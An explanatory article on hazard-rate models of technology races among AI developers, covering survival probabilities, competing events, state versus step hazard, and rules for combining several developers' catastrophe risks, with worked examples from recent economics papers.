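# Hazard-rate models of technology races in which every developer can cause a catastrophe

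## Hazard rates, survival and races

In hazard-rate models of technology races, several firms, laboratories or states work towards the same breakthrough. The first to reach it wins a large prize, but any developer can cause a catastrophe before then that ends the race for all of them. Most recent models concern advanced artificial intelligence and treat loss of control over a powerful system as the catastrophe, but the same mathematics would fit any research whose accidents can ruin outsiders.

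*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model in which only the winning team's level of safety determines whether disaster follows. In a hazard-rate race, by contrast, the danger builds up during the race and comes from the eventual losers too. Even a developer that works very carefully or drops out therefore remains exposed to accidents in other developers' laboratories.

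### Measuring a danger that builds up over time

Medical statisticians have long used hazard rates to study patients who may relapse or die at any moment during a trial. The hazard rate is the rate per unit of time at which an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If the hazard rate of a catastrophe at time t is h(t), and none has occurred so far, the chance of one in the next short interval dt is h(t)·dt. If the hazard is 1% a month throughout a race, a race that reaches the tenth month has a 1% chance of catastrophe in that month. At the start of the race, the chance of a catastrophe in the tenth month is slightly lower, about 0.91%, because a catastrophe may end the race before then.

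The cumulative hazard, H, is the area under the curve of the hazard rate, h(t), over a period. The survival probability is the chance that no catastrophe has occurred by the end of that period. To derive it from H, we can divide the period into short intervals of length dt. The chance of getting through each interval without a catastrophe is 1 − h(t)·dt. Surviving the whole period requires getting through every interval, so these chances multiply, and their product approaches e^(−H) as the intervals shrink. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 − e^(−H).

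Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year, which adds up to H = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is less than 12% because the hazard in later months applies only to races that survived the earlier ones. H is not a probability and can exceed 1. At H = 2, for example, the probability of catastrophe is about 86%. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, suggest interpreting H as the number of events expected if the event could happen repeatedly.

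People who talk about risk usually give a probability per period, such as "1% a year". A probability p corresponds to a hazard of −ln(1−p) per period. The two numbers are nearly equal for small risks but differ for large ones. A probability of 1% corresponds to a hazard of 0.01005, and a probability of 50% to a hazard of 0.69. Health economists routinely convert between the two. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a study of blood-clot prevention after hip and knee replacements, converts a two-year probability into a yearly rate, then converts that rate into a yearly probability. A risk of 19% over two years, for instance, becomes a rate of about 0.105 a year and then a yearly probability of 10%, rather than the 9.5% that halving would give.

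Modellers prefer to work with hazards because, unlike probabilities, they can be added. A safety measure that halves the hazard rate at every moment exactly halves the cumulative hazard H, but how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe depends on the initial probability.

| Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard H | Probability after H is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.5% |
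| 10% | 0.105 | 5.1% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 29.3% |
| 75% | 1.386 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.605 | 90% |

Halving the hazard roughly halves the probability of catastrophe when that probability is low, but it lowers a 99% probability only to 90%. A claim that a policy "halves the risk" is therefore ambiguous in models that start from a high risk, and the reader has to check whether it refers to the hazard or the probability.

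The probability of surviving to a given date depends only on H, the total hazard accumulated by then. Two races with the same H are equally likely to reach the end, even if the hazard is constant in one and concentrated in the last few weeks of the other. The timing of the hazard matters once developers can slow down or stop partway through.

### Memoryless races and competing events

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate stays constant. The waiting time until the catastrophe then follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of one divided by the hazard rate. At 1% a month, the average wait is 100 months, and the chance that a catastrophe has happened reaches one half after about 69 months. The distribution is memoryless, so a race that has run for two years without a catastrophe has the same 11% chance of one in its third year as it had in its first.

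A constant hazard rate is convenient because a developer deciding what to do in month 24 faces the same problem it had at the start, so the modeller needs to solve it only once. But it is a strong assumption, since it rules out developers that grow safer with practice and systems that grow more dangerous as they improve. It also assumes that everyone knows the hazard rate. Someone unsure whether the true rate was 1% or 0.1% a month would reasonably take two years without a catastrophe as some evidence for the lower one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers another interpretation of a constant hazard, in which disaster strikes when the technology crosses a level that nobody knows in advance and that follows an exponential distribution.

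Success can also have a hazard rate, which is the rate at which someone achieves the breakthrough, given that nobody has yet. The race then has two kinds of event, success and catastrophe, and the outcome depends on which comes first. Statisticians treat this as a problem of competing events. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* describes the case of a hospital patient who may either improve or die, where the two hazards add up to the hazard of either event happening. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events*, a recent guide for trial statisticians, extends the sum to any number of kinds of event.

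Take a success rate of 3% a month and a catastrophe rate of 1% a month, both constant. Something then happens at a rate of 4% a month, and the chance that nothing has happened by month t is e^(−0.04t). For success to come first and to come at time u, nothing may have happened before u, and success must occur in the short interval that follows. The chance of that is e^(−0.04u) × 0.03·du. Adding these chances up from the start to month t gives

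(0.03/0.04) × (1 − e^(−0.04t)),

which climbs towards 0.03/0.04, or 75%, as t grows. The remaining 25% is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. With constant rates the odds do not depend on when the race ends. Whether the first event comes in month 2 or month 50, it is three times as likely to be a success.

The simple conversion formula gives a wrong answer here. Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017) warn makers of medical decision models about this error in *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*. Applied to the catastrophe rate alone, the formula gives a probability of 11.3% for the first year. The correct probability is 9.5%, because success comes first in some races that would otherwise have ended in catastrophe. Over a long horizon, the formula's answer approaches 100%, while the correct probability approaches 25%.

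Much therefore depends on the assumption that success ends the period of danger. Gan states this assumption explicitly and suggests that it may hold because a highly capable AI system still under human control could help make its successors safe. If it doesn't hold, the 25% covers only the risk from the race itself and excludes any risk after the breakthrough.

### The two-rate race

The smallest model that contains all of these parts needs only two constants. Each developer i exerts effort x_i, which we can think of as researchers or computing power. This effort brings success at rate a·x_i and causes a catastrophe at rate m·x_i, so a measures how productive the research is per unit of effort and m measures how dangerous it is. Let X be the total effort of all developers. If accidents and breakthroughs at different developers are independent, somebody succeeds at rate aX and somebody causes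 a catastrophe at rate mX.

Three results follow directly from the arithmetic of competing events:

- The race lasts 1/((a+m)X) on average.
- Success comes before catastrophe with probability aX/(aX+mX), which simplifies to a/(a+m). Call this q, the survival odds of the technology (it is a probability, in spite of the name).
- Developer i wins with probability q·x_i/X, its share of total effort multiplied by the chance that anybody wins at all.

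Suppose that a is 0.03 and m is 0.01 per month, and that three developers each exert one unit of effort. The race lasts a little over eight months on average. Each developer has a 25% chance of winning, and there is a 25% chance of a catastrophe and no winner. If one developer doubles its effort, its chance of winning rises to 37.5%, each rival's falls to just under 19%, and the average race shortens to about six months, but the probability of catastrophe is still 25%.

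Because q does not depend on total effort, hurrying changes when the race ends and who wins it, but not the chance of catastrophe, provided that the developers continue until one of them succeeds or causes a catastrophe. This result depends on both rates being proportional to effort. If the danger rose faster than effort, for example because rushed teams skip tests, a faster race would be more dangerous. A faster race would be safer if some danger accrued every month whether anyone worked or not. The two-rate race is useful mainly as a baseline for measuring the effects of such changes.

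### How developers choose their effort

To work out which efforts developers would choose, rather than assume them, modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. In the example, one unit of effort each is not an equilibrium if a second unit costs a developer less than an extra 12.5 percentage points of winning are worth to it, because some developer will then double its effort. If all three double, each again has a 25% chance of winning, but pays for twice the effort, and the race takes half as long.

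So an equilibrium may be an outcome that every developer dislikes. Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange that illustrates this. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and said he thought so. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be very hard to reach.

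Developers in these models also discount the future, so they value a prize less the longer they must wait for it. At a discount rate r, a prize worth 1 at time t is worth e^(−rt) today. Gan uses a rate of 0.25% a month, at which a prize one year away keeps about 97% of its value. Discounting gives even a developer without rivals a reason to hurry. In the two-rate race, extra effort does not improve such a developer's odds of success, so if effort is free and only the prize is at stake, discounting is its only reason to hurry.

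### Who builds these models

The method comes largely from economists of innovation, who have studied patent races between firms since the 1970s. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) say that their paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, adds to this tradition a disaster hazard that research creates and all firms share. Researchers in AI governance, such as Armstrong and colleagues, started with the danger and added the competition. Scholars of politics and public policy have also taken up the subject. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

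Much of this literature is very new. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which ties the chance of ruin to the speed of deployment, dates from December 2025. The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh are from July and September 2026. Gan's paper followed in November, around the same time as companion papers on related problems, such as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), on how to verify that developers are holding back. Public argument had moved in the same direction. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up, and other heads of AI companies voiced support.

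These works are theoretical, and several are working papers that have not been peer reviewed. Any figures in them for the risk of catastrophe are inputs chosen to show how a model behaves. Gan states that the paper's baseline numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk.

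## Which activities create the hazard

In the two-rate race, the hazard is proportional to effort, so developers who work twice as hard create twice the hazard. In other models it depends on the speed of progress, the capability level that systems have reached, or how far capability is ahead of safety. The difference is clearest when all developers pause, because a pause ends the hazard if it depends on effort or speed, but not if it depends on the capability level or its lead over safety.

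| The hazard depends on | What happens when all research stops |
|---|---|
| Effort | It drops to zero at once and returns when work resumes |
| Speed of progress | It drops to zero at once, and a slow restart brings less of it back than a fast one |
| Capability level reached | It continues at the same rate for as long as the systems exist |
| Capability in excess of safety | It continues, but declines as safety catches up |

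Effort is what a developer puts in, such as researchers and chips, and speed is how fast capability rises as a result. Speed need not be proportional to effort. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, and that the same computing power produces more research as AI systems begin to help with the work.

Even a pause that removes all danger while it lasts may leave the total hazard unchanged, because developers must still do the postponed work. The amount of hazard they create per unit of progress determines the total.

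### When speed makes no difference

In the two-rate race, the chance that catastrophe comes first is m/(a + m), or 1/3 if a = 0.1 and m = 0.05 per month. Both rates are proportional to effort at every moment, so effort cancels out of this ratio. The result therefore holds even if effort rises, falls or stops for a year, and however many developers supply it. Each unit of effort carries the same chance of success and the same chance of catastrophe whenever it is spent, so racing tends to end the race sooner but doesn't change the chance that catastrophe comes first.

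A temporary pause delays the outcome without changing the odds, but permanently abandoning the project lowers the chances of both catastrophe and success. If the developers quit after five units of total effort, the chance of catastrophe falls from 33% to 18% and the chance of success falls from 67% to 35%. In the remaining 47% of cases, neither has happened by the time they quit.

### When speed changes the odds

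Now suppose that haste is dangerous in itself. Let each of n developers exert effort x and create a hazard of m·x² instead of m·x. Somebody then succeeds at rate n·a·x, and somebody causes a catastrophe at rate n·m·x². The chance that catastrophe comes first is

n·m·x²/(n·a·x + n·m·x²) = m·x/(a + m·x).

The number of developers still cancels out if each keeps to the same effort, but one factor of x remains. With a = 0.1 and m = 0.05, doubling every developer's effort from 1 to 2 raises the chance of catastrophe from 1/3 to 1/2. If every developer reduces its effort, the chance of catastrophe now falls, in addition to the race taking longer.

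Some danger may also exist whether or not anyone is working, for instance from systems already in use. If a constant b = 0.05 a month for each developer is added to the earlier hazard of m·x, the chance of catastrophe becomes (m·x + b)/(a·x + m·x + b). It falls from 50% at x = 1 to 43% at x = 2, and approaches 1/3 as effort grows. In this case a faster race is safer because it leaves less time for the constant hazard to cause a catastrophe.

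If both departures hold, so that each developer's hazard is m·x² + b, an intermediate level of effort is safest. The hazard per unit of effort is m·x + b/x, which is lowest at x = √(b/m). With the numbers above, the safest level is x = 1, where the chance of catastrophe is 50%. At half or double that effort, the chance is about 56%. The safest level falls as b shrinks, but it stays above zero as long as b is positive.

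Whether racing raises the risk in these models therefore depends on which formula the modeller chooses.

### State hazard and step hazard

Writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) drew a similar distinction before economists put it into equations. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition. The EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), though it notes some earlier mentions. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029.

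Andy Fitch, interviewing the philosopher Toby Ord about Ord's book *The Precipice*, described state risks as dangers to address as fast as possible and transition risks as dangers to manage as sustainably as possible. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a step risk. Postponing it does not increase that risk, but it exposes humanity to state risks for longer.

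The formal version that race modellers borrow comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their subject is the long-run survival of civilisation, with no rival developers. They begin with pure state hazard, in which the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. Since technology passes through each level once, they can add up the hazard level by level instead of month by month:

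H = ∫ δ(A)/(speed at A) dA.

The time spent at each level of technology is inversely proportional to the speed of development. If a stretch of technology carries a hazard of 1% a month, crossing it in ten months adds 0.10 to the cumulative hazard, and crossing it in five adds 0.05. Acceleration therefore lowers the total, even if it raises the risk over the next few years by bringing a more dangerous period closer. If development stops permanently at any level with a positive hazard, catastrophe is eventually certain.

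"In the end" may be a long time. In the main simulation, today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, and a civilisation frozen at that rate would have an even chance of lasting about 690 years. A sudden ten-year leap forward in that simulation raises the probability of long-term survival only from 65% to about 65.7%. The argument also requires safer technology to lie ahead. If the hazard never falls towards zero, the civilisation cannot survive in the long term, whether or not it hurries.

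Their fuller hazard function also makes room for danger from the act of development:

hazard rate = δ̄ · A^α · (speed)^ζ · x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the scale, and α governs whether advanced technologies are more dangerous than simple ones. Here x is a policy choice between 0 and 1, not a measure of effort. It is the share of possible consumption that society does not give up for safety, and β measures how strongly the hazard responds to it. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how the hazard depends on speed. With policy held fixed, the hazard incurred per unit of new technology is proportional to (speed)^(ζ−1), so doubling the speed halves it if ζ = 0, leaves it unchanged if ζ = 1 and doubles it if ζ = 2.

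At ζ = 0 this is pure state hazard. At ζ = 1 it is step hazard in the strict sense, a fixed danger per unit of capability gained, and the ratio result holds again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this case to the economist Charles Jones's model of "Russian roulette", in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger and the time between pulls makes no difference. The race with a hazard of m·x² corresponds to ζ = 2.

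When ζ is above zero and there is no state hazard, stopping altogether is safest, because society never attempts the later and perhaps deadlier experiments. Slowing down while still intending to reach them all lowers the total risk only if ζ exceeds 1. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe, because some risky technology already exists. They conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may be high. A passage from the newest version, which the blog post *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, adds the case in which the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate can then be finite, but any state risk keeps it above zero, as in the race with a safest speed of √(b/m).

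Much of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism may not apply to a race, because it depends on a planner who gives up more consumption for safety as society grows richer. Racing developers have no such planner unless a government acts as one. With a planner, a brief acceleration can lower the total even for some values of ζ above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, and that it fails for equipment that every laboratory needs separately.

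Their result also assumes that everything affecting the hazard accelerates together, and they give an example in which it doesn't. Let the hazard rate be A/(1+t)², where safety measures improve with calendar time t, regardless of technology. If A grows like the square root of 1+t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and civilisation survives with a probability of about 14%. If A grows like (1+t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Acceleration is fatal here because safety measures don't speed up with technology. Models in which slowing AI saves lives generally include some version of the assumption that safety improves with calendar time.

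### A hazard equation with safety knowledge

Gan's model has such a clock, along with both kinds of hazard:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of a developer's best system, on an index from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The months between these two milestones are the takeoff period.

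The state hazard, h(F), is the danger per month of having a system of capability F in use. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, and reflects the training of stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Multiplying k(F) by the pace, in units of capability per month, gives a monthly rate that can be added to h(F). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper, attributes this split to Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Because k(F) multiplies the pace itself and not its square, crossing a given stretch of capability involves the same total step hazard at any speed, unless safety knowledge has grown in the meantime.

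S stands for that knowledge, and increasing it reduces both hazards by the same factor. Its scale is logarithmic, so adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, halves both hazards from then on. In Gan's scenario S grows by 0.086 a month, so the hazard at any given capability and pace halves about every eight months and falls to 0.36 of its initial value after a year.

A pause removes the step hazard at once. The state hazard continues at the level set by the frozen capability, but shrinks as S grows. Computing power keeps accumulating during the pause. In Gan's scenario, a developer that resumes after a year can advance twice as fast as when it stopped, so a one-year pause delays the finish by less than a year.

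The most debatable assumption may be that S grows steadily. The general model lets the yield of safety research vary with capability, since stronger systems could make the research easier or harder, but the scenario holds it constant. If researchers could learn how to control advanced systems only by working with them, they would learn little during a pause at a low level of capability. Half of the learning in the scenario needs no dedicated computing power, so knowledge would accumulate even at a developer that devoted no computing power to safety.

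### The value of a month

Delay has two opposing effects in this equation. Developers reach each level of capability with more knowledge, but they also spend more months exposed to the state hazard. Gan measures the balance with the value of a month, V, which is the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. V is calculated as the increase in cumulative hazard when a developer devotes a slightly larger share of its computing power to capability research, divided by the number of months saved.

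If V is 1% a month, an extra month lowers H, not the probability of catastrophe, by 0.01. At the racing speed in Gan's scenario, where the probability of catastrophe is 75%, V is 8.3% a month, but one month of delay cuts that probability by only about two percentage points.

V can also be negative. Let the state hazard be the same at every level, let there be no step hazard, and let knowledge grow at a constant rate σ (sigma). If development takes T months, the cumulative hazard is

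H = ∫₀ᵀ h·e^(−σt) dt = h·(1 − e^(−σT))/σ,

which rises with T. One more month adds about h·e^(−σT), so V equals −h·e^(−σT). Knowledge makes each month safer than the one before, but it does so on the calendar's schedule, whatever the developer does. Slowing down only adds another month at the end, and even a relatively safe month carries some danger.

The conclusion reverses when step hazard is the only hazard, because the developer has a fixed set of dangerous steps to take and delay lets it take them with more knowledge. The table compares the two cases, using Gan's σ of 0.086, a steady pace and hazards chosen for illustration.

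| Source of danger | Catastrophe probability, 18 months | Catastrophe probability, 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| State hazard only, 5% a month before knowledge | 37% | 42% |
| Step hazard only, adding up to 1 before knowledge | 40% | 30% |

Real cases would presumably mix the two, and state hazard may also rise with capability, in which case delay allows knowledge to build up before the hazard reaches its worst levels. If research later resumes at its old pace, a pause of D months multiplies all the hazard still to come by e^(−σD). During the pause, the current state hazard, c, adds c·(1 − e^(−σD))/σ. The pause therefore lowers the total if the hazard still to come exceeds c/σ. The length of the pause changes the size of the effect, but not whether the pause helps or harms.

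With σ = 0.086 and a current state hazard of 1% a month, pausing lowers the probability of catastrophe only if the cumulative hazard ahead exceeds 0.116. If that hazard is 0.5, pausing for a year reduces the probability from 39% to 22%. If it is 0.05, the same pause raises the probability from 5% to 9%.

This makes a pause just before the finish look like a mistake if, as Gan assumes, the danger ends when the takeoff does, because little hazard remains and the systems are at their most dangerous. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If the finished system stayed dangerous, much more hazard would lie ahead and a late pause could still be worthwhile.

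If σ, the productivity of safety research, is zero, delay only adds exposure to the hazard, and in Gan's scenario no developer would then slow down, even under a common rule. As σ rises, a month of delay at first becomes more valuable. Past some point its value falls, because the knowledge already gained has left less hazard to remove.

### Do existing systems stay dangerous?

Fudenberg and Koh's two papers make opposite assumptions about which activities create the hazard. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it. Each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good, and the hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

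If the hazard is an unknown threshold, a firm that has reached a given level without crossing it can stay there safely, because surviving the development of a system proves that the system is harmless.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume a safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, that advances at a constant speed g. This speed is slower than the firms' top speed, and the firms cannot change it. Let D be the amount by which the most advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold. The hazard is zero when D is zero or negative. It may jump to a positive level as soon as D exceeds zero, and it never falls as D grows.

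When both firms pause, D shrinks at speed g, so the danger lasts for another D/g months. Suppose the leader is ahead of safety by six months of full-speed development, safety advances at half that speed, and the hazard is a constant 1% a month while the gap lasts. The pause must then last twelve months, and the probability of a catastrophe during it is 11%. Under the assumptions of *Racing to Ruin*, that probability would be zero. If the firms slowed to speed g instead of pausing, the gap would stay at six months and the hazard at 1% a month indefinitely.

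Safety knowledge reduces the hazard in Gan's model but never eliminates it, whereas safety can eliminate the hazard in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A firm can even keep advancing forever without risk if its capability does not exceed the threshold. But once the leader has passed the threshold, agreeing to stop is no longer enough to avoid the remaining danger.

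## How separate hazards combine into total risk

A model with several developers needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines their hazards into one total. The total may be the sum of the hazards, the largest of them, their average, or the hazard of whichever developer wins. Suppose that three developers each create a hazard of 1% a year for ten years, and that no developer ends the race early by succeeding. The probability of catastrophe over the ten years is 25.9% if the total is the sum of the hazards, but 9.5% if it is the largest of them.

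### Independent accidents

Accidents are independent if one at a given laboratory makes one elsewhere neither more nor less likely. A catastrophe is avoided only if every developer avoids causing one, so the chances of avoiding it multiply. If developer i causes a catastrophe with probability p_i, the total probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n), or 1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

If three developers each have an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Adding the three probabilities gives 30%, which is too high because it repeatedly counts cases in which more than one developer would have caused a catastrophe.

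| Risk from each of three developers | Sum of the probabilities | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2.97% |
| 10% | 30% | 27.1% |
| 30% | 90% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 150% | 87.5% |

Adding the probabilities never understates the total risk and overstates it by at most half the square of their sum. If the probabilities add up to 10%, the error is at most half a percentage point, however many developers there are. Cumulative hazards add exactly, a result called the sum rule. Each factor 1 − p_i equals e^(−H_i), and multiplying these factors adds the exponents, so the total cumulative hazard is H₁ + H₂ + … + H_n.

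The same arithmetic applies to different kinds of danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that several independent risks make a catastrophe from AI development more likely, and that solving technical alignment would remove only one of them. The paper also describes a danger that doesn't fit the sum rule. In an accumulative catastrophe, successive disruptions weaken society until it can no longer recover, so no single developer's accident would be enough to cause it.

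The sum rule fits best when the danger comes from how each laboratory works. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, cite an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that began in a Soviet weapons laboratory, and the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, which also seems to have come from a laboratory. A second laboratory working with the same pathogens would be another place they could escape from, even if it lagged years behind the first.

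### When only the frontier is dangerous

Fudenberg and Koh use the maximum rule in both of their papers. The hazard depends on the frontier, the most advanced capability level any developer has reached, so a rival that is almost as advanced adds nothing to the hazard.

In *Racing to Ruin*, disaster strikes at an unknown threshold of capability. If that threshold is the same for every developer, the total risk depends only on the highest level anyone has reached. Suppose the hazard is 2% per level of capability, and one firm has reached level 10 and its rival level 8. With a common threshold, the rival adds no risk because it has only reached levels that the leader has already shown to be safe, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18.1%. If each firm had its own independent threshold, the levels would add up to 18 and the risk would be 30.2%. So whether to use the maximum or the sum depends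 on whether the danger comes from the technology itself or from each developer's version of it.

The maximum rule sets total risk equal to the hazard of the most advanced developer, so a firm that is behind adds no danger until it passes the leader. In the equilibrium with restraint in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, such a firm therefore develops at full speed. The rule would poorly describe a follower that catches up by skipping tests, because the most advanced developer has the largest hazard only if all developers are equally careful.

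The maximum rule also changes the result of the two-rate race. With a = 0.03, m = 0.01 and three developers who each exert one unit of effort, successes still arrive at a combined rate of 9% a month. If only the largest hazard counts, catastrophes arrive at 1% a month instead of 3%, and the chance that catastrophe comes first falls from 25% to 10%. Each additional developer then shortens the expected race without raising the monthly catastrophe rate.

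### Dividing by the number of developers

Gan's main model uses the average rule:

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N)/N.

If all developers devote the same share of their computing power to capability research, the total risk is the same for any number of developers. Gan chose this rule to isolate the effect of competition on behaviour from the simpler effect of having more laboratories where an accident could happen. The rule would describe an industry whose members divide a fixed amount of dangerous work, but in Gan's model each new developer brings its own computing power. The rule is therefore a normalisation, and Gan says it does not estimate how an additional developer would change the physical risk.

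For three developers, averaging their hazards is the same as adding a third of each. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe at racing speed is 75%, so each developer contributes a cumulative hazard of 0.462 and would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 37% if it were the only one. If three more developers join at the same pace, the probability remains 75% under the average rule, but rises to 94% if each of them also contributes 0.462. Gan also runs this second version as a check. This arithmetic doesn't cover how developers adjust their pace when rivals enter.

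The rule also determines how much one developer can achieve by slowing down. Suppose one of the three slows to the pace that would be best for all of them jointly, where its cumulative hazard is 0.06 before the division by three, while the other two carry on as before. The average falls from 1.386 to 0.944, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 61%. Under the maximum rule, the probability would stay at 75%.

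When all developers publish their capability findings at once, they share a single frontier, so Gan averages their research shares and calculates one hazard from the average. With two developers at a research share of 50% and one close to zero, the average is about 33%. In Gan's scenario, even a share of 25% carries a 66% risk. One developer's restraint therefore lowers the risk less than it would with separate frontiers, because the average remains fairly high and the hazard rises steeply at low research shares but slowly at high ones.

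### When only the winner's safety counts

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues assume that total risk depends only on the winner's safety level. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If three teams all choose a safety level of 0.9, the risk is 10%, because only the winner can cause a disaster. If all three could cause one independently, the risk of at least one disaster would be 27.1%.

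Armstrong and colleagues defend the rule in a footnote, arguing that a careless team that reached a disastrous AI first would by definition have won. This is reasonable if the danger comes only from the finished system and only one such system can exist. But it leaves out accidents during development and rivals who later finish a dangerous system of their own.

The teams' choices depend on enmity, e, which measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at e = 0.4, a team regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the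 one case in n in which it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal when s·e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(e·n), or full safety if μ/(e·n) exceeds 1.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, three teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities each choose a safety level of 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 33%. The risk rises to 50% if each team knows only its own capability, since a weak team can only hope to win by lowering its safety level. It rises to 53% if all capabilities are public. The strongest team then always wins, but it has to lower its safety level when the second team is close behind. If losing teams could also cause disasters and the uninformed teams still chose 2/3, the risk would be 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%.

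They would probably not choose 2/3 in that case. Emery-Xu and colleagues start from the same rule in a race between two states, then let both states affect the risk. They find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's, whatever the states know about each other. They attribute this to a public-good effect, in which each state would prefer the other to provide the safety that protects both.

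In their model, a weaker state can also win by luck. The total risk before the winner is known is then the average of the developers' risks, weighted by their chances of winning. If a careless developer has a 10% risk and a 70% chance of winning, and its only rival is a careful developer with a 2% risk, the total risk is 7.6%. If cutting corners improves a developer's chance of winning, careless developers count for more in this average.

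### One example under all four rules

The table applies each rule to three developers over ten years. The winner-only calculation assumes that each developer is equally likely to win and counts only the winner's hazard over those ten years.

| Rule | Three hazards of 1% a year | Hazards of 0.5%, 1% and 3% | Hazards of 1% and 3% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 25.9% | 36.2% | 33.0% |
| Maximum | 9.5% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
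| Average | 9.5% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| Winner only | 9.5% | 13.4% | 17.7% |

Three of the rules give the same result when developers are identical, so readers may be unable to tell which of the three a model uses if it includes only identical developers. The results differ when developers are unequal or their number changes.

The last column shows what happens when the most careful developer leaves. The risk falls slightly under the sum rule, stays the same under the maximum rule, and rises under the other two. The rise makes sense if only the winner matters, because the careful developer might have beaten a more dangerous rival. Under the average rule, the rise has no physical cause. The two remaining developers are as dangerous as before, but the formula now divides their combined hazard by two instead of three. The average rule is therefore safest to use for comparisons between identical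 developers, which is mainly how Gan uses it.

### Care as a public good

Economists had studied several of these formulas long before they applied them to AI. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) asks how much people contribute to a public good under different rules for combining their contributions. A sea wall is a weakest-link good if each citizen of a low-lying island builds the wall along their own stretch of coast, because the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Missile defense is a best-shot good if several batteries fire at a single incoming missile, because only the best shot matters. In the ordinary case, the total is the sum of the contributions.

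Under the maximum rule, restraint is a weakest-link good, because total risk depends only on the developer with the highest hazard. In the example with hazards of 0.5%, 1% and 3%, the developer at 1% could eliminate its hazard and the total risk would remain 25.9%. Under the sum rule, the same reduction would lower the total from 36.2% to 29.5%. A safety technique that any developer can copy is closer to a best-shot good, because one discovery protects everyone even if the others contribute nothing.

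Hirshleifer's analysis helps show whose effort matters, but it doesn't apply to how developers behave in a race. On the island, the only gain from a low wall is the saved building cost, so people have good reason to match their neighbours. In a race, the developer taking the fewest precautions may also be the most likely to win, which gives the others a reason to reduce theirs.

*Interdependent Security* (Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, 2003) comes closer to the sum rule. In its main example, an airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from a careless airline. Because a plane can be destroyed only once, each airline gains less from its own screening when the others are careless.

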